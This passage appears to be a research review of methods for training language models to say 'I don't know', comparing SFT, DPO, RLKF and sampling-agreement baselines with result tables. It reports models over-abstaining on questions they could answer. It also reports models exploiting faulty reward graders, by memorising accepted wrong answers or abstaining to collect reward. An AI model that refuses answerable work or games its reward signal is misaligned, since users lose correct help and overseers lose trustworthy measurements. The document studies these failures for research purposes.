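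Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Their reward was +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each wrong one. Omitting a claim scores zero, so including it raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. Because checking every fact during reinforcement learning was too slow, they trained a reward model to predict the total reward.

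The reward model also lacks many of the facts. In short experiments with Llama 2 7B, Kang and colleagues found that a reward model judges answers to unfamiliar questions by the labels that unfamiliar examples had in its training data. It predicted that unfamiliar answers were correct when those examples had all been correct, and wrong when they had all been wrong.

One argument is that a reward model does more damage by scoring a claim too high than by scoring it too low. If it gives a false birth date a high score, reinforcement learning teaches the model being trained to include such dates. If it gives a true date a low score, the usual result is a missing detail.

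Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a "conservative" reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar material. They sampled long answers from the same Llama 2 model the reward model was built on and labelled them with an automatic fact checker. Since Llama 2 tends to be wrong about unfamiliar material, most unfamiliar examples got low rewards. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has learned many facts Llama 2 hasn't.

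| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model, so it didn't improve simply by saying less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model made up a small yellow dog called Sam. The conservative version described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

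However, answers sampled from Llama 2 are also more like the ones the reward model later scores, which could explain some of the improvement. Abstention pairs built from a model's own answers should have both advantages, since every unknown question supplies a wrong answer that must score below "I don't know".

Ranking preference pairs only by the share of claims that are true encourages a model to omit too much. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that removing false claims shortens an answer, so the more accurate reply in a pair is usually the shorter one. A model trained on these pairs with DPO can then learn to give much shorter answers.

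To prevent this, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10% and whose shares of true claims differed by more than 10 percentage points. After SFT followed by DPO on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's share of claims supported by a web search rose from 45% to 68%, and its number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 25.7. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 38% of the time.

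Reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy alone had a similar problem. The next table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Judge prefers new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The accuracy reward didn't shorten the answers, possibly because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with ten scores 0.91.

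The model learned a different shortcut, adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, one answer identified Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, stated that few details about his work were available, and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for answers that a language model judged better than the original model's.

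### Can a model exploit the reward model's mistakes?

Training against an imperfect score can raise that score while making the replies worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this using one reward model in place of human raters and a second trained to imitate it. Optimising replies against the second model, whether by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, eventually lowered the scores they received from the first.

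The trained model may learn to guess rather than abstain if the reward model overrates wrong answers, and it may stop giving correct answers if the reward model underrates them.

The most direct evidence comes from the 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026). They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each to answer short questions or abstain. The graders were mostly other language models that estimated whether an answer was correct, not reward models trained on pairs. An accepted answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a rejected answer 0.

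The trained models exploited graders that accepted wrong answers, but mostly by memorising answers to individual training questions. To test this, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After the models had trained against it, this grader accepted about 84% of their wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance.

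The effect was much larger when a grader rejected most of the correct answers to one type of question. Llama 3.1 8B knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Its training data included none of those questions and just twelve similar ones that it answered correctly. A strict grader rejected eleven of those twelve answers, and after training Llama declined to answer 98% of the 187 questions. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the declined questions correctly, so it still knew most of those capitals.

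The grader also had the right information. It put the chance that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 96%, but its cut-off for accepting an answer was 98%. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only a more lenient grader's verdicts on the twelve training answers. Llama declined to answer 5% of the questions about former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected.

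Models trained with these graders said "I don't know" to about as many questions they could answer as models trained with random rejections did, so the problem didn't show in the overall figures. With these graders, though, those refusals were concentrated in particular types of question. Taking a majority vote of five graders didn't help, because they mostly rejected the same answers.

A reward model trained on abstention pairs could pass on a preference for abstaining in the same way. Xu and colleagues' final reward model favoured abstaining on 29% of the GSM8K problems the language model could solve. If those problems have something in common, reinforcement learning might teach the language model to decline nearly all problems of that type. They break down abstentions by type only for arithmetic, so their results don't show whether this happens.

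A model can also abstain to collect reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studied fixed formulas that reward a model for stating how confident it is. Under some of them, a wrong answer with very low confidence could earn more than an honest attempt. Small Qwen and Gemma models generally abstained more as their accuracy fell, apparently because "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer and was easy to give.

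The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage but doesn't correct the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from that model. Yue and Vance still needed it to keep training stable. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy halved in two runs with a lenient grader.

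## What happens to accuracy and coverage?

Cheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues published the most detailed results, in two 2024 papers. Both groups trained Llama 2 chat models, which Meta released in 2023. These models have far less factual knowledge than current ones, so their absolute scores no longer matter much. The differences between training methods are still informative because each group compared several methods on the same model. All the tests were closed-book, meaning the model had to answer without documents or tools.

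### Comparing with random abstention

Xu and colleagues' method, RLKF, uses reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on abstention pairs. In a test on 11,313 TriviaQA questions, coverage fell from 97.7% to 68.2%. Correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1% of all questions, and wrong answers from 38.8% to 18.1%.

A drop in wrong answers doesn't prove that the model learned which questions it would get wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random also lowers the number of wrong ones. Randomly replacing the original model's answers with "I don't know" until coverage reached 68.2% would have left about 41% of all replies correct and 27% wrong. Replacing only wrong answers to reach the same coverage would have left 59% correct and 9% wrong. RLKF's results were about halfway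 between the two.

| Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 58.9% | 38.8% | 2.3% |
| Same answers, withheld at random | 41.1% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Same answers, withheld perfectly | 58.9% | 9.3% | 31.8% |
| Cautious system prompt | 42.4% | 36.3% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for helpfulness | 51.7% | 36.7% | 11.6% |
| RLKF | 50.1% | 18.1% | 31.8% |

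The model in the helpfulness row serves as a control because it used the same algorithm and training prompts as RLKF, but its reward model was trained without abstention pairs. Compared with that model, RLKF gave only 1.6 percentage points fewer correct answers but half as many wrong ones, so the drop in errors came mostly from the abstention pairs and not from reinforcement learning in general.

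The cautious prompt is Llama 2's default system prompt, which includes an instruction not to share false information if the model doesn't know the answer. It did worse than random abstention, which would have left 47% correct and 31% wrong at the same coverage. The prompt lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by only 2.5. Some previously correct answers may have become wrong answers instead of abstentions, since a long prompt can change what the model answers as well as whether it answers.

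RLKF reduced correct answers by 8.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 20.7. If a correct answer scores 1 point and an abstention scores 0, this raises the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.43 points.

The advantage over random abstention may be smaller on later models. When Wei and colleagues reran RLKF on Llama 3.1 8B, it gave only two to three points more correct answers than random abstention would have at the same coverage, averaged over four benchmarks.

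### Winning back correct answers

Cheng and colleagues compared more methods on the same TriviaQA questions. Their truthfulness score is the sum of the other two columns.

| Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA | Correct | Abstained on unknown questions | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 |
| PPO with a reward model | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 |
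| Best of ten with a reward model | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 |

SFT raised the truthfulness score almost eight points above prompting by abstaining often, but correct answers dropped by almost nine points. Applying DPO to an SFT model reversed that drop, raising correct answers by 10.7 points over SFT alone, but abstentions on unknown questions fell by 7.6 points.

All three shares are available only for SFT. For DPO, the remaining 22% of questions could be wrong answers, over-abstentions or both, but the SFT results allow a rough estimate of the split. The unknown questions that the SFT model attempted made up 8.8% of the test, and it answered 6.0% of the test wrong. If all of its wrong answers were on those unknown questions, and the DPO model did equally well on the unknown questions it attempted, the DPO model would have got about 11% of all questions wrong and abstained on about half.

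On that estimate, DPO added twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. A user who considers a wrong answer more than twice as bad as a correct answer is good would therefore prefer the SFT model. The labels used a stricter standard, ten correct samples out of ten, but only 83% of the answers attempted by the SFT model trained on them were right.

Brahman and colleagues (2024) also used preference training to reduce excessive caution in *The Art of Saying No*. They built CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, such as questions with false premises and questions nobody can answer. SFT on these requests made models decline some ordinary ones too, so the researchers added preference pairs that ranked complying with an ordinary request above declining it. CoCoNot covers many reasons for declining besides missing knowledge, so the result is evidence that such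 pairs can undo excessive caution in general, but not that they teach a model what it knows.

### Why SFT scored higher on Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models trained on TriviaQA on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. SFT scored 69.92 for truthfulness, compared with 67.95 for best-of-ten, 66.51 for DPO and 65.21 for PPO. DPO answered more questions correctly than SFT, 20.9% compared with 15.9%, but the share of questions that were unknown to the model and that it declined to answer was 8.4 points lower.

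One explanation is that preference training carries over poorly to new questions, and another is that the new questions were harder. Under the ten-out-of-ten standard, 45% of the TriviaQA questions counted as known for Llama 2, compared with only 25% of Natural Questions. When most questions are unknown, abstaining more tends to raise the truthfulness score. A model that always abstained would score 75.35 on Natural Questions, higher than every trained model in the paper, but only 54.95 on TriviaQA, lower than all of them.

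The two explanations can be separated by converting the results into rates that don't depend on the mix of known and unknown questions.

| Test and method | Correct answers per 100 known questions | Abstentions per 100 unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, SFT | 63 | 84 |
| TriviaQA, DPO | 87 | 70 |
| Natural Questions, SFT | 65 | 72 |
| Natural Questions, DPO | 85 | 61 |

(A few correct answers were to questions labelled unknown, so the middle column is slightly too high as a measure of how many known questions the model got right.)

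DPO's gain on known questions and its loss on unknown ones are similar in both tests. If the models had kept their TriviaQA rates on a test with Natural Questions' mix of known and unknown questions, SFT would have scored 79.0 and DPO 74.4. That 4.6-point gap is larger than the actual gap of 3.4, so the mix alone is enough to explain the reversal. With either test's rates, DPO scores higher when more than about 36% of the questions are known.

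Both methods also abstained on a smaller share of the unknown questions in the new test, a drop that the overall comparison hides. SFT's rate fell from 84% to 72% and DPO's from 70% to 61%, so abstention carried over only in part. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because string matching is less reliable on Natural Questions and will have marked some correct answers as wrong. A model that answered such a question would look as if it should have abstained.

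Abstention rates were much higher on ALCUNA, a benchmark of questions about invented entities. Each entity is made by altering a real one's attributes, so no model can have learned the answers. On 8,857 of these questions, the DPO model abstained 98.1% of the time, SFT 98.0%, best-of-ten 98.3% and PPO 92.7%. But the original model already abstained on 91.7% when prompted to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, whereas with the same prompt it abstained on only about 54% of the unknown TriviaQA questions. Invented entities seem easy to recognise. Questions the model gets right six times in ten are a much harder test, and users are also likely to receive plausible wrong answers to them. ALCUNA also can't detect over-abstention, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score.

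### Why did SFT do well on arithmetic and badly on word problems?

Xu and colleagues' results for RLKF and SFT also appear to conflict. Their reliability score balances accuracy against errors according to how often the model answers. SFT scored higher on arithmetic (61.2 to 56.5), but RLKF scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (41.5 to 20.8). They concluded that SFT overfits to its training questions and that RLKF generalises better.

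| Test and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, no system prompt | 36.1% | 59.4% | 4.5% |
| Arithmetic, SFT | 52.4% | 37.8% | 9.8% |
| Arithmetic, RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, no system prompt | 24.6% | 73.8% | 1.6% |
| GSM8K, SFT | 4.7% | 15.5% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K, RLKF | 17.0% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

SFT won on arithmetic mainly because it made the model better at arithmetic. It trained the model on the chosen replies from the preference pairs, which included the model's own correct answers to questions it only sometimes got right. Correct answers rose by 16 points, which more abstention could not have caused. RLKF lowered correct answers by 4 points but gave less than a third as many wrong answers as SFT. RLKF is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.8.

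RLKF's abstentions on arithmetic were also well placed. It declined about 90% of the multiplication problems, got 8% right and only 2% wrong. On addition, it declined 4%, got 73% right and 23% wrong. GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2024, got half of the same multiplication problems wrong and never abstained.

On GSM8K, RLKF answered more problems correctly than SFT mostly because it attempted 57% of them, while SFT attempted 20%. If the original model had abstained at random, it would have answered 14.4% of all problems correctly at RLKF's coverage and 5.1% at SFT's. RLKF beat random abstention by less than three points and SFT did slightly worse than random, so neither model learned much about which word problems it could solve.

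The comparison also favoured RLKF because its training included 3,000 GSM8K problems without their answers, 2,000 for the reward model and 1,000 for the reinforcement learning. The SFT model was trained only on arithmetic, so word problems were new only to it. A fair test of generalisation would have excluded GSM8K from both models' training.

Whether RLKF does better than SFT depends on the measure. On GSM8K, SFT has a correct-minus-wrong score of −10.8 and RLKF has −23.4, because RLKF's rate of wrong answers was 25 points higher and its rate of correct answers only 12 points higher. Abstaining on every problem would have scored zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that RLKF does slightly worse on GSM8K if errors are weighted heavily.

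Wei and colleagues found an even larger collapse on GSM8K after SFT. They trained a newer model on factual questions from CRAG in three ways. The first was a version of R-Tuning in which the target is "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers is correct. The second was ordinary SFT, where every target is the correct answer. The third was SFT on the model's own written reasoning, some of which ended in "I don't know".

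| Training on factual questions | Correct on GSM8K | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary SFT | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

Ordinary SFT destroyed most of the model's ability to solve the problems and didn't teach it to abstain. The ability was probably lost because the training targets were bare answers, so the model stopped writing out the working that school maths needs. R-Tuning's targets were also bare answers. SFT on the model's own reasoning largely avoided the damage, though it taught very little abstention on maths. At least part of SFT's apparent weakness therefore comes from the replies it trains on. Preference pairs built from a model's own full answers avoid this problem, and SFT on such answers can too.

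### Is training better than checking whether samples agree?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, sample several answers and return the most common one only if enough of them agree. Xu and colleagues tested this with five samples per question and used ChatGPT to extract the final answer from each, so they counted the cost as ten times that of a single reply.

| Test and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Reliability |
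|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, agreement | 37.9% | 20.1% | 42.0% | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic, RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 56.2% | 56.5 |
| GSM8K, agreement | 20.1% | 22.9% | 57.0% | 44.6 |
| GSM8K, RLKF | 17.0% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 41.5 |

On GSM8K, agreement gave more correct answers than RLKF and little more than half as many wrong ones, but it used more compute. On arithmetic, agreement had higher reliability, with 6.0 points more correct answers and 8.2 points more wrong ones, so RLKF is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.73. Agreement also has an advantage unrelated to abstention, because the most common of several answers is usually more likely to be correct than a single answer.

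Withholding an answer when the model gave its words a low probability takes less compute, because it needs only one reply. With a threshold chosen on 100 GSM8K problems, this method got 13.9% right and 27.8% wrong and abstained on 58.3%. A third of its attempts were correct, slightly more than RLKF's 30%. But the threshold transferred poorly between tasks. When Xu and colleagues used the one they had chosen for arithmetic, the method abstained on only 1.2% of GSM8K problems and got 75.1% wrong. RLKF clearly did better on arithmetic, where the threshold chosen on GSM8K gave only 21.2% correct answers and 14.1% wrong ones. RLKF's main practical advantage is that it needs neither a threshold nor extra samples after training.

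In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues made a more careful comparison using Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. For each trained model, they adjusted the threshold on the untrained one until both attempted the same share of questions, then compared the percentage of attempted answers that were wrong. This removes the advantage a model can gain on some measures by answering fewer questions and on others by answering more.

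One of their ways to decide which answers to withhold was semantic entropy. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how scattered the groups are. Another was a probe of the model's internal state, like the one in GeoDe. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, 29.0% of attempted answers were wrong after R-Tuning. At the same coverage, the untrained models had 23.6% wrong with semantic entropy and 24.8% with the probe. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this works out to:

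| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.1% |
| No training, semantic entropy | 68.6% | 5.3% | 26.1% |

SFT to abstain therefore did worse than leaving the model untrained and having something outside it decide which answers to withhold. The probe's result also weakens the argument about compute, since the probe needs only one reply per question. The probe does need a set of answers already marked right or wrong, but so does the usual way of building preference pairs.

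At a fixed coverage, training can reduce errors by helping a model answer more questions correctly or choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated these two effects in Wei and colleagues' reinforcement learning, which directly scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The trained models had a lower error rate than the untrained ones because their answers were better, not because they chose better which ones to withhold. About 84% of their abstentions were on questions the original model got wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

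The same split explains the arithmetic result, where SFT scored high because it gave more correct answers. It also suggests a stronger comparison for any abstention method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly, then used the probe to withhold doubtful answers. This produced a lower average error rate than any of the three abstention methods they tested, two of which used reinforcement learning. They didn't test DPO or a reward model trained on preference pairs. DPO could well have done better than R-Tuning, since it beat SFT in Cheng and colleagues' main test, but whether it would beat a probe on an accuracy-trained model is unknown.

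### Pairs that ignore what the model knows

Two other studies used DPO to teach abstention, with much less success. Both ranked answers against abstentions without regard to whether the model could answer the question.

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) used about 217,000 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants lose points for a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question. The training data ranked the correct answer above an empty reply, which counted as abstaining, and the empty reply above the wrong answer.

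One study counted the correct answers lost to abstention by making the model answer even when it would have abstained, then checking those answers. With Llama 7B, ordinary DPO quickly taught the model not to abstain. A variant that selected the training examples on which the model was most uncertain taught it to abstain modestly more often on questions it would have got wrong. Under every method, the model abstained on at most a couple of percent of the questions it would have got right.

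The ranking failed even though this data contained all of it. Suppose the model doesn't know which of two names is correct. A pair that ranks the correct name above the empty reply makes abstaining less likely, and a pair that ranks the empty reply above the wrong name makes it more likely. If both kinds are equally common for every question, their effects roughly cancel on the questions the model doesn't know, where it should learn to abstain. Pairs built from the model's own samples avoid this, because a question it always gets wrong produces only pairs that favour abstaining.

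However, sampling from the model isn't enough by itself. In further tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, two small, old models, Mehta and colleagues collected new replies from the model during training and had GPT-4o mini rank them. Abstention stayed rare whichever way they chose the examples because, they explain, they could no longer ensure that the pairs contained abstentions. Cheng and colleagues' preliminary SFT and Xu and colleagues' ready-made refusals both address this problem.

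In the other study, *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) applied Cheng and colleagues' training methods to Pythia-12B, a 2023 model whose training text is public. They counted a TriviaQA question as answerable if they could find the answer in that text, whether or not the model gave it. About 95% of their training questions were answerable, and they used these in place of known questions when building the preference pairs.

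Their F1 score, which combines accuracy on attempted questions with the share of answerable questions the model got right, was 40.09 for DPO and 39.76 for SFT. That looks like a small improvement. Converting the published figures into the three shares shows that it had nothing to do with abstention:

| Pythia-12B on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30% | 68% | 2% |
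| SFT | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| DPO | 39% | 61% | under 0.1% |
| Best of ten with a reward model | 21% | 78% | 1% |

DPO almost eliminated abstention, as expected if about 95% of questions call for pairs that rank an answer above "I don't know". Best-of-ten did worse than prompting. Kusuma and colleagues attribute this to the weak SFT model, which supplied the candidate answers and was the starting point for the reward model.

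They defend their labels by arguing that a model can know an answer without giving it consistently. By their standard, 94.7% of the questions that Cheng and colleagues' rule would label unanswerable are answerable. This is a reasonable criticism of the word "unknown", but not a good reason to train a model to attempt those questions. Pythia got only about 41% of the answerable questions right after DPO, and a wrong answer doesn't help the user even if the right one was in the training text. The ranking should depend on whether the model would answer correctly, which the samples measure directly.

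### Larger and newer models

Cheng and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment, though not DPO, with larger versions of Llama 2. Each model had its own labels.

| Llama 2 chat after SFT | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28.6% | 6.0% | 65.4% | 83% |
| 13B | 33.9% | 7.2% | 58.9% | 82% |
| 70B | 57.8% | 8.7% | 33.5% | 87% |

The largest model attempted almost twice as many questions as the smallest and was right slightly more often when it did. Much of this is because it could answer more of the questions correctly. About 32% of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered correctly, compared with 29% for the smallest model. Because the largest model could answer more of the questions, random abstentions would have included such questions more often, so the similar percentages suggest it was somewhat better at choosing when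 to abstain. There was little sign of improvement between 7B and 13B.

The 70B result also depended on when training stopped. For the smaller models, Cheng and colleagues kept the version that did best on a set of validation questions. With the 70B model, the version with the lowest validation loss declined too many questions it could answer correctly, so they used the last version.

Few published tests of preference pairs use current models, but there is evidence on how these models behave when allowed to abstain. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave five current models 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions from January to September 2026. Each model answered every question three times with four options and three times with "I don't know" added as a fifth. The comparison changed only the options and involved no training.

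| Model | Correct without "I don't know" | Correct with it | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.8% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.7% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.0% | 18.9% | 17.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 35.6% | 9.8% | 7.3% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 84.6% |

All five models gave far fewer correct answers when they could abstain, but were right more often on the questions they attempted. GPT-6-Astra was the most extreme, attempting very few questions and getting 98.4% of them right. Its results with the four options suggest that about 52% of the answers it withheld would have been correct, so abstaining that often improves its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1.1. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would have raised Astra's score and lowered the other four models' scores.

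## How does the ranking change when a model works from documents or tools?

The models in the tests described so far mostly answered from memory. Many question-answering systems instead search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find along with the question. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It supplies facts the model never learned, but the search can also return irrelevant or wrong passages.

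With retrieval, whether a model should answer depends on whether it can answer unaided and whether the passages contain the answer. For example, the model answers the Suez Canal question correctly from memory six times in ten. If a passage gives 1869 as the opening year, the model should answer. If the search returns only passages about the Panama Canal, the decision again depends on how reliably the model recalls the date.

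Prompting a small model to judge whether the passages are sufficient doesn't work well. According to *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small model told to decline when the passages were insufficient often declined even when they were sufficient. Without the instruction, it almost always answered.

### Four cases

*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) starts from models that other researchers had trained to answer from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. That training makes them better at ignoring irrelevant text, but also teaches them to answer every question. To correct this, the method sorts training questions using two checks. First, the model answers each question ten times without passages, and the question counts as known only if all ten answers are correct. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages state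 or directly imply the correct answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, compared with 76% when simply searching for the answer's wording.

The two checks give four cases, each with its own pairs:

| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Chosen reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | "I don't know"; the model's wrong answer after reading the passages |
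| No | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know"; the model's wrong answers with and without the passages |
| No | No | "I don't know" | The model's wrong answers with and without the passages; the correct answer |

The correct answers come from the datasets, whereas the closed-book recipes used the model's own correct samples. The model still supplies the wrong answers. In the third case, it answers wrongly both with the passages and without them. Rejecting the answer it gave with the passages trains it to read them properly, and rejecting the one it gave without them trains it to discard incorrect stored knowledge.

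The full training set has 10,000 pairs, built from the short factual questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. When the researchers tested different sizes, 5,000 pairs gave better results than 10,000, which they attribute to noise in the larger set. They ran each experiment only once, so chance could also explain the difference.

### Should "I don't know" beat a correct answer?

In the fourth case, "I don't know" ranks above even the correct answer, which contradicts the usual ranking. The Suez Canal question falls into this case if the passages are about Panama, because six correct samples out of ten are too few for the answer to count as known. The model then trains on a pair that ranks "I don't know" above "1869".

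The argument for ranking "I don't know" above a correct but unsupported answer is that such an answer is a lucky guess. If a model guesses someone's birthday correctly and training rewards the guess, it may learn to guess other birthdays too. If training rejects only wrong answers, DPO can make "3 July" less likely and "15 June" more likely without making the model abstain. Rejecting the correct date as well further discourages the model from giving any date.

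The argument against these pairs is that the sampling test misses many answers the model knows fairly well, including most of those it gets right 90% of the time. For those questions, the pairs train the model against a correct answer it would usually give, whereas the usual pair rejects a year that is actually wrong. These pairs also have little visible effect on questions the model can't answer, because making the correct date even rarer changes nothing for the user if the model almost never produces it.

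The test may miss much of what the model knows. *Divide-Then-Align* counts about 29% of TriviaQA questions and 7% of Natural Questions as known to Llama 2 7B. Cheng and colleagues, who also required ten correct samples out of ten, counted 45% and 25% as known to the chat version of the same model. The prompt and the model version therefore seem to affect the result a great deal, and the researchers acknowledge that prompting can change it.

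None of their ablations removes only the pairs that reject a correct answer, so it isn't clear whether those pairs help. The closest one removes all the model's wrong answers, which leaves the correct answer as the only rejected reply in the fourth case. The model still abstained on 38.5% of unanswerable questions, but the SFT term in the loss may explain this.

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a later method, keeps this ranking. It uses the same four cases and also rejects the correct answer in the fourth, to prevent "lucky guesses". It adds a way to handle passages that contradict the model. A model that is sure of 1869 might retrieve a passage that gives 1859, and the four cases don't record how strongly the two disagree. ERA estimates the strength of the evidence from the question alone and again with the passages, then uses the conflict between the two estimates to adjust the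 preference training.

### Results with retrieved passages

*Divide-Then-Align* tested its models on 3,000 questions, each with three passages from Wikipedia. A question counted as answerable if the model could answer it without the passages or if the passages contained the answer. For Llama 2 7B, the overall score, which counts correct answers to answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones, rose from 46.2 to 64.1. The model answered 63.7% of the answerable questions correctly, down from 70.2%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 46.2% to 65.5%. It declined to answer 65.0% of the unanswerable questions, up from none.

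The next table converts these results, and those for two other models, into approximate shares.

| Model | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Before | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | After | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Llama 2 13B | Before | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | After | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | Before | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | After | 46% | 22% | 32% |

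Wrong answers fell by about half or more in all three models, while correct answers changed by only a few points. If the 7B model had abstained at random on 36% of the questions, it would have got about 30% right and 34% wrong. If it had abstained only on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it would have got 46% right and 18% wrong. Its actual result is about three quarters of the way from random to perfect abstention, compared with about half for Xu and colleagues' closed-book model on TriviaQA.

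Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. A correct answer to a question in the fourth case counts as an error, so withholding it doesn't lower the model's score. The test therefore can't show how many correct answers the model withholds because of the unusual ranking.

Most of the measured loss was on questions the model could answer only from the passages. The 7B model's accuracy on those fell from 61.7% to 52.8%, so it sometimes declined even when the passages contained the answer.

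SFT comes closer to preference training than the overall scores suggest. SFT alone made the 7B model abstain on most questions, as in the loss ablation. But with three worked examples in the prompt, one of them an abstention, the SFT model answered about 41% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, and abstained on 29%. Preference training gave about the same share of correct answers and eight percentage points fewer wrong ones.

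Checking whether samples agree worked less well here than in some of the closed-book tests. The starting model gave ten answers to each question and abstained unless more than five agreed. It answered about 45% of questions correctly and abstained on only 10%. On the other 45% or so, most of its answers agreed but were wrong. A stricter cut-off would have made it abstain more, but the comparison tested only this one.

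### Which pairs make the difference?

The researchers also retrained the 7B model with parts of the data removed, and with labels based on only one of the two checks.

| Training data | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cases | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Without questions both sources can answer | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Without questions only the model can answer | 35% | 17% | 48% |
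| Without questions only the passages can answer | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Without questions neither can answer | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Without the model's wrong answers | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| Labels based on the passages alone | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Labels based on the model's memory alone | 21% | 29% | 50% |

Without the fourth case, the model never abstained, which is unsurprising because "I don't know" was then the rejected reply in many pairs and never the chosen one. Leaving out any other case lowered the share of correct answers by three to seven points.

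Labels based on memory alone did the most damage. They trained the model to abstain on every question it couldn't answer from memory, even when a passage contained the answer, and such questions made up over 40% of the test pool. Only 43% of its attempted answers were correct, less than before the training, so it would have done better by abstaining at random. Preference pairs built from these labels are therefore a poor fit for a system that retrieves documents.

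Labels based on passages alone did less harm because few questions could be answered only from memory. They still made the model abstain more without making its remaining answers more accurate. With these labels, 62.9% of attempted answers were correct, compared with 65.5% with all four cases.

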